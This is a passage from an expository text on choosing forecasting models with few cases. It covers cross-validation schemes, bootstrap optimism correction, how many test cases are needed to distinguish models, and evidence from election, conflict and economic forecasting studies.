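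A popular teaching example probably overstates how much choosing predictors before cross-validation lowers the estimated error. In Stanford's *K-fold cross-validation*, 200 people have 1,000 random "genes" and a coin-flip diagnosis. The analyst keeps 20 genes before cross-validating and gets an error of 3%, when the true rate is 50%. By a rough calculation, this set-up should give an error of 20% to 25%, which is still far below the true rate.

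Tuning a model on the same cases used to score it causes a milder version of the same problem. Varma and Simon (2006), in *Bias in error estimation when using cross-validation for model selection*, simulated datasets of 40 patients in two equal groups, with 6,000 gene measurements unrelated to the groups. They tuned two kinds of classifier by cross-validation and took the lowest error as their estimate. The true error was 50%, but the estimate was below 30% in 18.5% of the datasets for one classifier and in 38% for the other. Nested cross-validation gave almost unbiased estimates. Tuning ridge or lasso on five predictors can bias the estimate much less, because a single λ can't change the predictions as much as settings applied to thousands of genes.

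Published prediction models are still often cross-validated incorrectly. *Clinical prediction models in psychiatry* reviewed 308 models, of which 110 were cross-validated. Only 25 of those 110 either nested all selection and tuning within the cross-validation or fixed the predictors in advance.

### Which split to use

A single random split is the simplest choice but a poor one for a small sample. *Developing clinical prediction models* points out that it can leave too few cases for both building and testing the model. A single split also tempts researchers to redraw it until they like the result.

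Cross-validation tests each model on every case, but the number of folds affects which model looks best. With fewer folds, each model is fitted to fewer cases and overfits more. The table uses the first section's formula for newly drawn, normally distributed predictors. It compares the five-predictor model with one that omits three predictors whose joint contribution to the vote has a variance of 0.3σ². Errors are in multiples of σ².

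| Scheme | Elections in each training part | Five predictors | Two predictors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final model, fitted to everything | 20 | 1.46 | 1.54 |
| Leave-one-out | 19 | 1.50 | 1.56 |
| Ten folds | 18 | 1.55 | 1.58 |
| Five folds | 16 | 1.67 | 1.63 |
| Half and half | 10 | 3.00 | 1.95 |

The five-predictor model is the better choice with 20 elections, and leave-one-out and ten-fold cross-validation give the same result on average. With five folds, the smaller model does better because each model is fitted to only 16 elections. Splitting the data in half makes the larger model look very poor.

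O'Connell and Speiser (2026), in *A Theory of Cross-Validation Variance*, divide the variance of a cross-validated score into a part from the sample and a part from the random assignment of cases to folds. To a first approximation, the variance of k-fold cross-validation is the same for any number of folds. Under reasonable conditions, leave-one-out has the lowest variance of all, despite its past reputation for noisy estimates. These conditions limit how much groups of cases can jointly affect the score, and a deletion rule that switches between models could violate them. Still, leave-one-out is a sensible default for 20 or 30 cases, and ten-fold cross-validation for a few hundred.

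With ten folds, the score depends on how the elections are randomly assigned, so the forecaster should repeat the whole procedure and average the scores. *Estimating misclassification error* recommends 10 to 30 repetitions. Repetition removes only the noise from the random assignment, not the noise from having only 20 elections. Leave-one-out has only one possible split, so it needs no repetition, but repeating the folds that tune λ within each training set still helps.

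Medical researchers often use the bootstrap instead. The forecaster builds the model on resampled data, as in the earlier check on stable selection, and scores it on both the resample and the original data. The average difference over many resamples estimates how much the original model's score on its own data is inflated, and the forecaster subtracts it from that score. *Re-evaluation of the comparative effectiveness of bootstrap-based optimism correction methods* (Iba, Shinozaki and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with 2,188 heart attack patients, 6.2% of whom died within 30 days. The C-statistic rose from 0.819 with eight predictors to 0.832 with seventeen. After correction the two models scored 0.810 and 0.811, so the nine extra predictors added almost nothing.

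An average resample contains only about 63% of the original cases, and every one of those also appears in the data used for scoring, which makes the correction too small. A variant called the .632 estimator therefore combines two scores:

0.368 × (score on the model's own data) + 0.632 × (average score on the cases that the resamples missed)

Another variant, .632+, puts more weight on the second score when overfitting is severe. In simulations by Iba and colleagues, all three methods worked well with at least about 10 events per variable. Below that, all three were biased, in directions that varied with the setting. The simulations tested only the C-statistic, so the results may not carry over to deviance.

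The bootstrap has another drawback when the comparison includes ridge and lasso. A resample repeats some elections, so when cross-validation tunes λ, copies of the same election can fall in both the training and scoring folds. The tuning then favors too little shrinkage, so nested cross-validation is safer for this comparison.

### Data in time order

A forecaster who predicts next year from past years may want to test the candidate models the same way, usually with an expanding window. For the election model, the forecaster fits each candidate model to the ten elections from 1948 to 1984 and forecasts 1988, then adds 1988 to the training data and forecasts 1992, and so on up to 2024. The tuning and the predictors must also use only information available before the election being forecast, which rules out growth figures that the government revised afterward. *BRIDGE* (2026) uses the term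 temporal leakage for future information that enters an earlier stage and makes the score too optimistic.

An expanding window has serious drawbacks in a small sample. Here it gives only ten test forecasts, and most come from models fitted to far fewer elections than the final model. By the formula behind the table above, the five-predictor model has an expected error of 3σ² when fitted to ten elections and 1.5σ² when fitted to 19. Its average over the ten forecasts is 1.96σ², compared with 1.46σ² for the version the forecaster will use. This tilts the comparison towards small models and strong shrinkage.

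Ordinary cross-validation folds are valid for ordered data if, given the predictors, the noise in one period is unrelated to the noise in others, and if the coefficients and the size of the noise stay the same over time. If the noise is related across periods, the neighboring periods used to fit the model share some of the omitted period's noise, and some of the overfitting goes undetected. When both conditions hold, the order of the cases adds no information, so using later elections to forecast an earlier one does no harm. This remains true when last period's outcome is a predictor, provided that it absorbs the dependence between periods.

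Monthly inflation or unemployment often fails the first condition, because a shock lasts for several months. Presidential elections are four years apart, so they probably come close to meeting it. The second condition is more doubtful because, as Campbell pointed out, the vote has varied much less since 1984 than before. A reasonable compromise is to use leave-one-out for the main comparison and check that the winner hasn't done unusually badly in the last few elections.

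In either scheme, related rows should be held out together. If the data are 1,000 state results from 20 elections, the forecaster should leave out all the states from one year at once. Otherwise a model can learn about a national surprise in 2016 from Michigan's result, making its error in Wisconsin smaller than it would be in a real forecast.

### Scoring a single forecast

For yes/no outcomes, the score is usually the deviance. The table shows how much one forecast adds to it.

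| Forecast probability | Cost if the event happens | Cost if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.21 | 4.61 |
| 0.7 | 0.71 | 2.41 |

Suppose the first row is a forecast from ordinary logistic regression and the second is the same forecast after shrinkage. Shrinking costs an extra 0.50 each time the event happens and saves 2.20 each time it doesn't. If such events fail with probability q, the shrunken forecast has the lower expected deviance when

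2.20q > 0.50(1 − q)

which means when q is above about 19%. Ordinary regression claims that only 10% will fail, so it can be somewhat overconfident and still beat a forecast of 0.7.

A small test can easily get this wrong, because one event can change the result. Over 20 such forecasts with three failures, the total deviance is 17.4 at a probability of 0.9 and 19.4 at the shrunken probability of 0.7. With four failures, the totals are 21.8 and 21.0, so the shrunken forecasts have the lower deviance. If the true failure rate is 10%, four or more failures still occur by chance about 13% of the time, and the shrunken forecasts score better. If the true rate is 30%, the unshrunken forecasts score better about 11% of the time.

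### How little a small test can decide

Comparing the candidate models case by case removes much of the noise. Suppose a scandal costs the incumbent party five points in one election, and every model misses by roughly five points. If one misses by 5.0 and another by 5.5, their squared errors are 25 and 30.25, and only the difference of 5.25 helps show which is better. Wager (2019), in *Cross-Validation, Risk Estimation, and Model Selection*, simulated 1,600 cases and compared two machine learning methods, one clearly more accurate than the other. Across 1,000 simulations, the cross-validated errors of the two methods had almost the same distribution. But within each simulation the errors were highly correlated, and the better method consistently had the lower error.

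Even so, small differences require a lot of test cases. Suppose one model is exactly right, so that its error on a new case is just the noise, ε. The other model's forecast is off by a further amount d, so its error is ε + d. The difference between the squared errors is

(ε + d)² − ε² = 2εd + d²

The noise on a new case is unrelated to d, so the first term averages zero, and the average gap is the average of d². Call this gσ², where g is the gap as a fraction of the noise variance. The first term also supplies nearly all the scatter when g is small. Its variance is 4 × σ² × gσ², or 4gσ⁴, so over m held-out cases the standard error of the average gap is

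2σ²√(g/m)

For the gap to be two standard errors, gσ² has to equal 4σ²√(g/m), which gives

m = 16/g

(If d is normally distributed, including the scatter of d² adds 8 cases.) The table also shows how many cases each model would need if the forecaster scored the two on separate sets. That number is 16/g², because the shared noise no longer cancels.

| Gap as a share of the noise variance | Same cases for both models | Different cases for each model |
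|---|---|---|
| 20% | 80 | 400 |
| 10% | 160 | 1,600 |
| 3% | 533 | 17,800 |
| 1% | 1,600 | 160,000 |

Even when the true gap is two standard errors, the observed gap will be smaller than that about half the time. To have an 80% chance of observing a gap of at least two standard errors, the forecaster needs about 32/g cases, or nearly 1,100 for a gap of 3%.

In the last section's example with five weak effects, the expected error was 1.36σ² for the 5% test and 1.17σ² for ridge at its best λ. If we treat ridge as the right model, showing this gap of 0.19σ² takes about 84 held-out elections, or more than 300 years of data. When both models are wrong, the number also depends on how much their forecasts differ. If the gap in expected error is gσ² and the average squared difference between the forecasts is vσ², the forecaster needs about 16v/g² cases. With a gap of 0.03σ² and an average squared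 difference of 0.10σ², that is almost 1,800 cases.

The same rule works for deviance, with g as the average gap in deviance per case, so the total gap over all the held-out cases has to be about 16. Suppose the true risk of civil war is 2% for every country-year and a model forecasts 4%. The gap is then 0.0127 per country-year. The approximation is rough for forecasts this far apart. By direct calculation, it takes about 1,000 country-years, containing about 20 wars, to show that the 4% forecast is worse than the true 2%.

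This problem is harder for cross-validation when the models are nested, meaning that one has all of another's predictors and more. Adding one useless predictor to a model fitted to n cases raises its error by about σ²/n. Here g is 1/n, so the 16/g held-out cases needed come to 16n. Cross-validation has only n, which is too few by a factor of 16 at any sample size. This is why *A Modern Theory of Cross-Validation through the Lens of Stability* (2025) warns that standard cross-validation has difficulty distinguishing the best regression model from a slightly overfitted one. Wager proved that cross-validation picks the better of two methods in large samples, but only for methods whose error falls more slowly as the sample grows than an ordinary regression's does.

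The Carnegie Mellon University notes also state that leave-one-out cross-validation keeps too many predictors even with unlimited data, and that k-fold cross-validation avoids the problem. The second claim is doubtful for ten folds, where a useless predictor increases expected squared error by σ²/(0.9n) instead of σ²/n and the shortage of test cases is almost the same. Either way, a predictor this hard to detect adds very little error to forecasts.

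### Tests of equal forecast accuracy

Economists often test whether two sets of forecasts differ significantly in accuracy. The best-known test, by Diebold and Mariano, takes the difference between the two models' losses in each period, divides the average difference by its standard error, and compares the result with a normal distribution. When the forecast periods are unrelated, this is a paired t-test.

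The test is unreliable for nested models, such as the election model with and without inflation. Its null hypothesis is that the two models would be equally accurate if the forecaster knew their true coefficients. Here, that means inflation's coefficient is zero, so with the true coefficients both models would give identical forecasts and the difference would have no variance. The observed difference then comes only from error in estimating the coefficients, and it doesn't follow the normal distribution. This error also counts against the larger model, which has one more coefficient to estimate, so the usual cut-off rejects the smaller model too rarely.

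*On Using Predictive-ability Tests in the Selection of Time-series Prediction Models* (Costantini and Kunst, 2018) compares the alternatives. Clark and McCracken developed tests for nested models, but the critical values for these tests must come from special tables or simulation. Giacomini and White changed the null hypothesis to one in which the two models forecast equally well with coefficients estimated from a sample of the size the forecaster has. This is closer to what a forecaster wants to know, and it matches the noncentrality rule for deleting a predictor.

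But none of this shows that a forecaster should use a significance test to choose a model. In simulations, Costantini and Kunst chose between a simple time-series model and a more complex one by comparing their errors over the second half of the data. In some versions, the complex model also had to pass a 5% test. Choosing by the lower error alone works like a significance test at a level of roughly 20%, so adding the 5% test makes the choice much more conservative. With 50 observations, the added test helped when the simple model was true or nearly so, and hurt when that model was clearly wrong. With 100 observations, it mostly hurt. The Diebold–Mariano test with normal cut-offs and the Giacomini–White test did worst when the models were nested. Choosing by AIC did about as well as the best tests and was much quicker.

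In a simulation of US output growth with 100 observations, the complex model had the lower error over the second half of the sample in 303 of 1,000 runs. It passed the Diebold–Mariano test in 58 runs and the Giacomini–White test in 3. Choosing the model by lower error, by the Diebold–Mariano test and by the Giacomini–White test gave forecast errors of 1.113, 1.112 and 1.114 respectively (in units of 10⁻⁴). The choice of rule therefore made practically no difference to accuracy, even though the rules picked different models in many of the runs.

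Confidence intervals from cross-validation can be too narrow. The usual standard error formula treats the held-out errors as independent, but each case helps to train the models that forecast the others. Bates and colleagues simulated lasso with 90 cases and 1,000 predictors, only four of which affected the outcome. Intervals that should have missed the true error 10% of the time missed it 31% of the time, and they needed to be about 1.6 times as wide to reach the intended rate.

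Intervals for the gap in error between two models can be less reliable than intervals for one model's error. Bayle, Janson and Mackey (2025), in *The Relative Instability of Model Comparison with Cross-validation*, compared two lasso fits with slightly different penalties, using 10 predictors, six of them useless. Intervals for the error of a single fit were accurate, but those for the gap were far too narrow, even with 100,000 cases. As the sample grows, the gap between the two fits becomes very small, and the effect of swapping one training case, though also small, becomes large relative to it. They proved that a single zero coefficient is enough to cause this for lasso. In their simulations, comparisons between two ridge fits did not have the problem. Computing a separate interval for each model and subtracting opposite ends gives a safe but wide interval for the gap.

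For a small forecasting regression, the paired differences and their standard error are worth reporting as a rough guide to the noise. The standard error may be too small, which can make a tie look like a win, so a gap of two standard errors suggests a real difference but doesn't prove one.

### What to do with a tie

Most comparisons on a few dozen cases will not produce a clear winner. McLatchie and Vehtari (2023), in *Efficient estimation and correction of selection-induced bias with order statistics*, advise extra care when the total log scores of two models differ by less than about 4 (8 in deviance). The usual standard error may then be too small.

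McLatchie and Vehtari report that when two candidates tie, the forecaster can usually take the more complex one, provided it has sensible priors. In a regression, that means ridge on all the predictors, since the penalty acts as a prior. The results of the last section also support this choice for predictors chosen on good theoretical grounds. A tie alone is no reason to prefer the model with fewer predictors; that habit comes from hypothesis testing, where the simpler model stands until the evidence rejects it. The forecaster can, however, reasonably break the tie by the cost of collecting the predictors.

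Averaging the tied forecasts is another option. If two models miss an outcome by a and b, the squared error of their average is

(a² + b²)/2 − (a − b)²/4

The squared error of the average of two forecasts is never more than the average of their squared errors, and it is lower whenever the forecasts differ. If two models are equally accurate and the average squared difference between their forecasts is 0.1σ², averaging lowers the squared error by 0.025σ². Stacking chooses the weights that would have given the best leave-one-out forecasts. With 20 elections those weights would be noisy, so equal weights are probably better.

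### The best of many scores

The held-out score of a model fixed in advance is an honest estimate of its accuracy. The score of whichever model came out on top is not, because the winner is partly the model that suited the noise in those particular cases. McLatchie and Vehtari estimate the size of this effect by supposing that K candidates are all equally good and that their scores differ only through normally distributed noise. The best score then beats the true value by about

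Φ⁻¹((K − 0.5)/K)

standard errors, where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into the corresponding point on the normal curve. This gives 0.7 standard errors for two candidates, 1.3 for five and 2.6 for 100. The formula assumes that the scores are independent. Ridge and lasso forecasts resemble each other, so for them the excess is usually smaller.

With 20 elections and candidates whose forecasts differ from a baseline's by 0.1σ² in average squared terms, the standard error of each gap in average squared error is 0.14σ². By the formula, the best of five equally good candidates would look better than the baseline by about 0.18σ², as large as the real gap between the 5% test and ridge in the earlier example. Most forecasters try more than five. Four versions of the approval rating, three measures of growth and five fitting rules make 60 candidates, and the best of them would look about 0.34σ² better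 by luck alone.

The first defense is to keep the list of candidates short and write it down in advance. If the list has to be long, the forecaster can use nested cross-validation, repeating the whole search on 19 elections in each round and using the winning model to forecast the twentieth. The resulting score accounts for the search. But as *Understanding predictive information criteria for Bayesian models* (2013) points out, correcting the score doesn't stop the search from overfitting. With 60 candidates and 20 elections, the search will often choose a worse model than the forecaster would have picked from a list of five.

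## Results from real forecasting problems

Forecasters of elections, wars and inflation have only one history to learn from, and it is usually short. Unlike researchers running simulations, they don't know the true effects and can't generate more cases to test their forecasts on. Few studies directly compare dropping predictors with shrinkage on a few dozen real cases, so most of the evidence comes from larger datasets or from studies that compared related methods.

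### The Economist's election model

The Economist's forecast of the 2020 US presidential election combined polls with a penalized regression on "fundamentals". The forecasters fitted the regression to the 18 elections from 1948 to 2016, using an elastic net and leave-one-out cross-validation. Its predictors were the president's approval rating and economic growth, and the effect of growth depended on whether the sitting president was running and on how many swing voters there were. The regression's typical error was 2.6 points of the two-party vote, presumably on the left-out elections. With 18 elections, that figure has a standard error of about 0.4 points, so the true value could easily be 2 or 3.4.

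The penalty itself probably had little effect. If the regression has two coefficients besides the intercept, each with a noncentrality of 3, then by the earlier formula for ridge, the best possible penalty lowers the expected squared error by about 1%. This reduces a typical error of 2.6 points by roughly 0.01 points.

It mattered more that the forecasters combined eight measures of the economy into one index before fitting anything, so they had to estimate one coefficient instead of eight. Estimating the other seven by least squares would have added at least 7σ²/18, or 0.39σ², to the expected error. According to the podcast Dear Analyst, The Economist criticized other election models for equations that overfit the past.

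The final forecast gave Joe Biden about 54% of the two-party vote, and he won just over 52%. A two-point miss is in line with the regression's typical error, but it is a weak test of the elastic net because it covers only one election and, by the last week, the model put more weight on polls than on fundamentals. *Information, incentives, and goals in election forecasts* (Gelman, Hullman and colleagues, 2020) uses this forecast as an example of how difficult it is to evaluate the calibration of presidential forecasts.

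### Equal weights

Some forecasters go further than ridge and don't estimate separate coefficients. They standardize the predictors, reverse the sign of any that should hurt the incumbent, add them up, and regress the vote on the total. This leaves one coefficient to estimate besides the intercept, however many predictors there are.

The method works well when the true effects are similar in size. For uncorrelated predictors, the total squared error of the coefficients, in the units used earlier, is

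1 + Σ(ψ − average ψ)²

The 1 comes from estimating the common coefficient, and the sum from ignoring the differences between predictors. The table compares equal weights with two rows from the earlier five-predictor example, assuming the forecaster knows the sign of each effect.

| Rule | One strong effect (4, 0, 0, 0, 0) | Mixed effects (3, 2, 1, 0, 0) | Five weak effects (1, 1, 1, 1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
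| No remedy | 5.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 |
| Ridge, best possible λ | 3.81 | 3.68 | 2.50 |
| Equal weights | 13.80 | 7.80 | 1.00 |

Equal weights beat ridge regression, even with the best penalty, when all the predictors have the same effect, but do badly when one predictor matters far more than the rest.

Wrong weights add less error when the predictors are correlated. Suppose the true effects of growth and approval are 2 points and 1 point, and the forecaster gives both 1.5. If the two are uncorrelated, this adds 0.5 squared points to the expected error. If their correlation is 0.9, it adds 0.05. With 20 elections and a noise of 3 points, estimating one more coefficient adds about 0.45, so equal weights forecast slightly worse in the first case and clearly better in the second.

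Graefe (2015), in *Improving forecasts using equally weighted predictors*, tested equal weights on nine established models of US presidential elections. *The robust beauty of improper linear models in decision making*, a post on Andrew Gelman's blog, quotes the results for the ten elections from 1976 to 2012. Giving each model's own predictors equal weights lowered the forecast error by 4% on average. An equal-weights model that pooled all the variables had an error 29% lower than that of the most accurate of the nine regressions.

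The 4% improvement is well within the range of chance. If it applies to the typical miss, it lowers the squared error by about 8%, and by the rule for held-out comparisons, it would take around 200 elections to establish a difference that small. Testing nine models adds much less evidence than it seems to, because all nine faced the same ten elections. The 29% improvement is more impressive, since it would halve the squared error, but it would still take about 24 elections for a difference of that size to reach two standard errors.

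The most accurate of nine regressions owes some of its accuracy to luck, which makes it a hard benchmark and counts in Graefe's favor. But the nine teams probably chose their predictors already knowing the results of many of these elections, which makes both the regressions and the pooled index look more accurate than they are. Most of the 29% gain also seems to come from using more information, since equal weighting alone gained only 4%. This is evidence against deleting predictors, but weaker evidence against estimating their weights with a penalty.

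### Civil wars

In *The perils of policy by p-value*, Ward, Greenhill and Bakke (2010) checked how well models of civil war predicted, in a field that had relied heavily on p-values. They argued that large studies of conflict had produced many statistically significant results but little accurate guidance about where wars would begin. They wrote that the field was unlikely to get far beyond naming GDP per capita and population as the major causes of civil war onset unless researchers routinely tested their models out of sample.

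A predictor can be highly significant and still forecast poorly. Suppose a hypothetical dataset has 6,000 country-years and 100 war onsets, and a condition present in 30% of the country-years doubles the risk of onset from 1.3% to 2.6%. The estimated effect has a t-statistic of about 3.5 and a p-value of about 0.0005.

The forecasts barely improve, though. The deviance falls by 1%, from about 1,017 to 1,005. The C-statistic, which is 0.5 for a model that ranks cases no better than chance, rises only to 0.58. No country's forecast ever exceeds 2.6%, so a user learns very little about where the next war will start.

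Overfitting can't fully explain the warning of Ward and colleagues, although Kindel (2016) summed it up that way in *Prediction and cross validation*, a set of slides for a Princeton reading group. In the example, the effect is real and the model has only one predictor, so there is almost no overfitting. The p-value is small because 6,000 country-years are enough to detect a weak effect.

Dropping the condition would still be a mistake, since it lowers the deviance by about 12 and a drop of more than 2 is enough to justify keeping it under AIC. But by the rule for held-out comparisons, showing the benefit would take more than 8,000 new country-years. When a predictor fails to improve held-out forecasts of rare events, that is therefore only weak evidence that it is useless. Statistical significance is likewise weak evidence that a predictor is useful.

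Better data may improve conflict forecasts more than dropping predictors or shrinking coefficients. *Toward a new generation of conflict prediction* (2013) describes a model that predicts conflict monthly, up to six months ahead, and accounts for each country's social and geographical surroundings. Its forecasts were about as accurate as its fit to the previous ten years, so overfitting was apparently not a serious problem.

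### Bagging a significance test

Economists have compared deletion and its alternatives on real data more often than political scientists have. One alternative is bagging (bootstrap aggregating), in which the forecaster repeats the deletion on many resamples of the data, as in the earlier check on stable selection, and averages the resulting forecasts. A borderline predictor passes the test in some resamples and fails in others, so averaging shrinks its coefficient instead of keeping it at full size or dropping it.

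For uncorrelated predictors and large samples, bagging multiplies each least-squares coefficient by

1 − Φ(t + c) + Φ(t − c) + [φ(t − c) − φ(t + c)]/t

where t is the predictor's t-statistic and c is the cut-off. The table gives the factor for a 5% test.

| t-statistic | Factor under the test | Factor after bagging |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.32 |
| 1.0 | 0 | 0.42 |
| 1.9 | 0 | 0.69 |
| 2.0 | 1 | 0.72 |
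| 3.0 | 1 | 0.93 |

Bagging therefore turns deletion into a kind of shrinkage. Like the model averaging described earlier, it removes the jump at the cut-off, but it keeps more of the weakest predictors. In *How Useful is Bagging in Forecasting Economic Time Series*, Kilian and Inoue asked whether measures of real economic activity improve forecasts of US consumer price inflation. They found that bagging was either almost as accurate as the best alternatives or more accurate.

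### 143 American economic series

Stock and Watson ran a much broader test in *Generalized Shrinkage Methods for Forecasting Using Many Predictors* (2012). They used 143 quarterly US series from 1960 to 2008, including output, employment, prices and interest rates, and forecast each series one, two and four quarters ahead.

Series like these are highly correlated, so Stock and Watson first converted them into principal components, which are weighted sums of the series that are uncorrelated with one another and ordered by how much of the common movement each one captures. At every forecast date from 1985 on, they fitted each method to the latest 100 quarters with 50 components as predictors. They used cross-validation within those 100 quarters to choose the cut-off for deletion and the settings of the other methods. When scoring a quarter, they left it and several quarters on either side out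 of the fit, so that neighboring quarters wouldn't leak information about it.

The benchmark used only the first five components, fitted by least squares without any test or penalty. The table shows each method's root mean squared forecast error relative to that benchmark, for the median series.

| Method | One quarter ahead | Two quarters | Four quarters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares on all 50 components | 1.110 | 1.087 | 1.066 |
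| Deletion by t-statistic | 1.048 | 1.030 | 1.048 |
| Bagging | 1.022 | 1.011 | 1.016 |
| Bayesian model averaging | 1.014 | 1.009 | 1.014 |
| First five components | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| The series' own last four values | 1.007 | 0.990 | 0.980 |

Every remedy improved on keeping all 50 components, and the two smooth methods did better than deletion. Deletion's typical forecast error was about 3% larger than model averaging's. For a single series, this gap could easily be chance, because establishing it would take about 240 quarters and the test had only 95. But Stock and Watson also split the series into 13 categories, such as wages and housing. Across the three horizons, deletion had a higher median error than model averaging in 36 of the 39 comparisons. The categories rise and fall together, so the comparisons aren't independent, but it's hard to attribute the whole pattern to chance.

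No remedy beat the five-component benchmark for the median series. That benchmark also deletes predictors, since it drops 45 of the 50 components. But the forecaster ranks the components by how much of the variation in the original predictors they explain, without using the outcome, so noise in the outcome can't affect which ones stay. The election forecasters' index of eight economic measures had the same advantage.

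In the last row, a regression on each series' own last four values beat the benchmark for more than half of the series at two and four quarters ahead. One quarter ahead, the benchmark beat this regression for 85 of the 143 series, but model averaging beat it for only 51 and deletion for only 33. None of the methods helped much for price inflation, where Kilian and Inoue found bagging promising. Four quarters ahead, the median relative error for the price series was 0.973 with the regression on past values, 0.998 with bagging and 1.035 with deletion.

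These figures may slightly understate the remedies' accuracy, because estimating the tuning settings from only 100 quarters adds noise. When Stock and Watson scored the methods by cross-validation on the full sample, the median errors were a little below the benchmark's. Those scores are too favorable because they don't account for the tuning. They concluded that the true ratio of the methods' errors to the benchmark's was probably very close to 1.

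### Are economic data sparse?

Deletion and lasso work best when a few predictors have most of the predictive power. Giannone, Lenza and Primiceri (2017), in *Economic Predictions with Big Data*, studied how often that is true. They used a Bayesian model in which each coefficient is nonzero with probability q, and every nonzero coefficient comes from a normal distribution centered on zero. A low q means few nonzero coefficients, and q = 1 is ridge. They estimated both q and the amount of shrinkage from the data.

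| Outcome | Cases | Candidate predictors | Estimated pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly US industrial production | 659 months | 130 | In between, with q around 0.23 |
| Long-run economic growth | 90 countries | 60 | Dense |
| Return on US stocks above Treasury bills | 68 years | 16 | Little information either way |
| Returns on individual US stocks | 1.4 million stock-months | 144 | In between |
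| Murder rates in US states | 576 state-years | 284 | Sparse |
| Court rulings on government takings of property | 312 circuit-years | 138 | Dense |

Only the murder data looked clearly sparse. Even there, the most useful predictor, the square of income, appeared in just 65% of the models the procedure sampled. For industrial production, the best models used about 30 of the 130 predictors, but the data weren't enough to identify which 30.

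This is compatible with Stock and Watson's success with only five components, although the two findings seem to conflict. Each component is a weighted sum of 109 series, so a model with five of them is sparse in components but gives some weight to every series. A forecaster who deletes series one at a time is looking for sparsity in the original predictors, which may not exist.

Giannone and colleagues then tested the methods on held-out data. For the growth data, they fitted each model to a random half of the countries, forecast the other half, and repeated this 100 times. For stock returns in excess of Treasury bill returns, they began with data from the 17 years from 1948 to 1964 and forecast one year at a time up to 2015. Their full model averages over many sets of predictors. They compared it with averages restricted to small models, with ridge, with several kinds of lasso, and with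 forward selection, which adds predictors using significance tests.

Restricting the average to models with at most five or ten predictors made the forecasts worse, except for murder rates. Picking one small model instead of averaging usually made them even worse. Lasso and the test-based methods beat the full average in only a few cases, and only slightly. For annual stock returns, the dataset closest in size to a small forecasting regression, accuracy hardly depended on the number of predictors.

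The full average differs from ridge and can do better. In the court data, ridge had a good log score, which is based on the probability a forecast gave to the actual outcomes, but only because its forecasts were vaguer. Its point forecasts were less accurate, which the log score alone would not have shown.

The researchers also identified the best single model for each dataset after scoring thousands of test forecasts. The averaged forecast's mean squared error was 29% higher than that model's in the growth data and 16% higher for annual stock returns. Nobody could have picked those models in advance, and part of their lead is luck, because each was the best of many. The 100 splits of the growth data also provide less evidence than their number suggests, because they reuse the same 90 countries.

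The finding that economic data are rarely sparse has two caveats. The method assumes a particular distribution for the nonzero coefficients, although it recovered the right degree of sparsity in simulations that broke this assumption. It can also mistake a sparse problem for a dense one when a few useful predictors are highly correlated with many useless ones, because a combination of the useless ones can substitute for the useful ones. Giannone and colleagues acknowledge this and note that it may then be impossible to tell from the data whether the problem is sparse or dense. The distinction matters little for forecasting unless the correlations change.

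### British inflation in the pandemic

Selecting predictors with a strict significance test sometimes beats lasso on real data. *High-dimensional forecasting with known knowns and known unknowns* (2024) compared the two on UK inflation, using 13 quarterly forecasts from the start of 2020 to the start of 2023. The test-based method tests each candidate predictor separately, with a strict cut-off that accounts for the number of candidates. At one quarter ahead, it added only wage growth to the basic model, in three of the periods.

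Lasso chose too many variables by comparison. The forecasts were very similar most of the time, but for the third quarter of 2020 lasso predicted a large drop in inflation, followed by a rebound. A likely reason is that the first lockdown had just pushed many economic measures far outside their usual range, which is the danger from shifting predictors described earlier.

A short regression on past inflation with two extra inflation terms gave more accurate one-quarter forecasts than either method. The study didn't test whether any of the differences were significant, on the grounds that 13 errors, each related to the ones before, are too few for a reliable test. Lasso's standing in this comparison depends largely on one quarter in a very unusual year, so the ranking is weak evidence of which method forecasts better.

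### When the past is a poor guide

In most of these comparisons, reasonable methods differ by a few percent and there are only ten to about a hundred test cases, so the scores can't show which method is best. Collecting more history doesn't always help, because the relationships between variables change. In Stock and Watson's full sample, the five-component model's one-quarter-ahead forecasts were more accurate than forecasts from a series' own past values for more than 75% of the series, but for 1985 to 2008 alone the share was closer to half. US economic series became less volatile in that period, and also harder to predict from one another.

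Changes like this also shrink the relative gaps between methods. In the earlier example with five weak effects, the 5% test had an expected error of 1.36σ² and ridge had 1.17σ². If voters respond to the economy differently at the next election, both models use outdated coefficients. If this adds 0.5σ² to each model's error, the test's disadvantage falls from 16% to 11%, and a held-out comparison needs more elections to detect it.

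The Economist's forecasters tried to model one such change by letting the effect of growth depend on the number of swing voters, reasoning that a polarized electorate responds less to the economy. The idea is sensible but difficult to check with 18 elections. Other changes can't be modeled at all. The Bank of England overestimated inflation in the last quarter of 2022 because it correctly expected higher energy prices but didn't anticipate the government's guarantee to limit household bills. Neither deletion nor shrinkage would have corrected that forecast, because nothing in the past data pointed to the guarantee.

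## When shrinkage does not improve the forecasts

Most of the evidence so far favors shrinkage on average, but in a forecaster's one sample it may change nothing or make the forecasts worse. This can happen for several reasons, some of which the forecaster can check for.

### When the coefficients need no shrinkage

Riley and colleagues estimated the best single shrinkage factor, S, for three medical models. One predicts children's lung function from age, height, sex and smoking. The other two, one for low-risk patients and one for high-risk patients, predict blood pressure a year ahead from seven predictors. The researchers refitted each model on 1,000 bootstrap resamples and averaged the shrinkage factors. They then repeated this on random subsets of the patients.

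The last column of the table gives a rough estimate of the most that shrinkage could reduce the forecast error. Estimating p coefficients adds about pσ²/n to the error, and shrinking by the best single factor, S, removes a share 1 − S of that, so the reduction is p(1 − S)/n in multiples of σ².

| Model | Cases | S (range of 95% of resamples) | Largest expected saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lung function | 654 | 1.00 (0.96 to 1.04) | under 0.01% of σ² |
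| Blood pressure, high risk | 253 | 0.98 (0.87 to 1.10) | 0.06% |
| Blood pressure, low risk | 262 | 0.94 (0.77 to 1.18) | 0.2% |
| Blood pressure, low risk | 100 | 0.82 (0.52 to 1.27) | 1.3% |
| Blood pressure, low risk | 50 | 0.78 (0.43 to 1.21) | 3.1% |

The lung function model needs no shrinkage because it has many cases, few predictors and an R² of 0.81, meaning that it accounts for 81% of the outcome's variance in its own sample. The high R² matters as much as the number of cases. When the researchers refitted the model to only 20 children, the average shrinkage factor was still close to 1, with a range of about 0.9 to 1.1.

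The uniform shrinkage formula gives the same answer. In a linear model, χ² is about (n − k)R²/(1 − R²), which is 2,767 for the full sample and 64 for the 20 children, so the shrinkage factors are 0.999 and 0.94. For 20 elections and five predictors, a factor of 0.9 requires a χ² of 50, or an R² of about 0.78.

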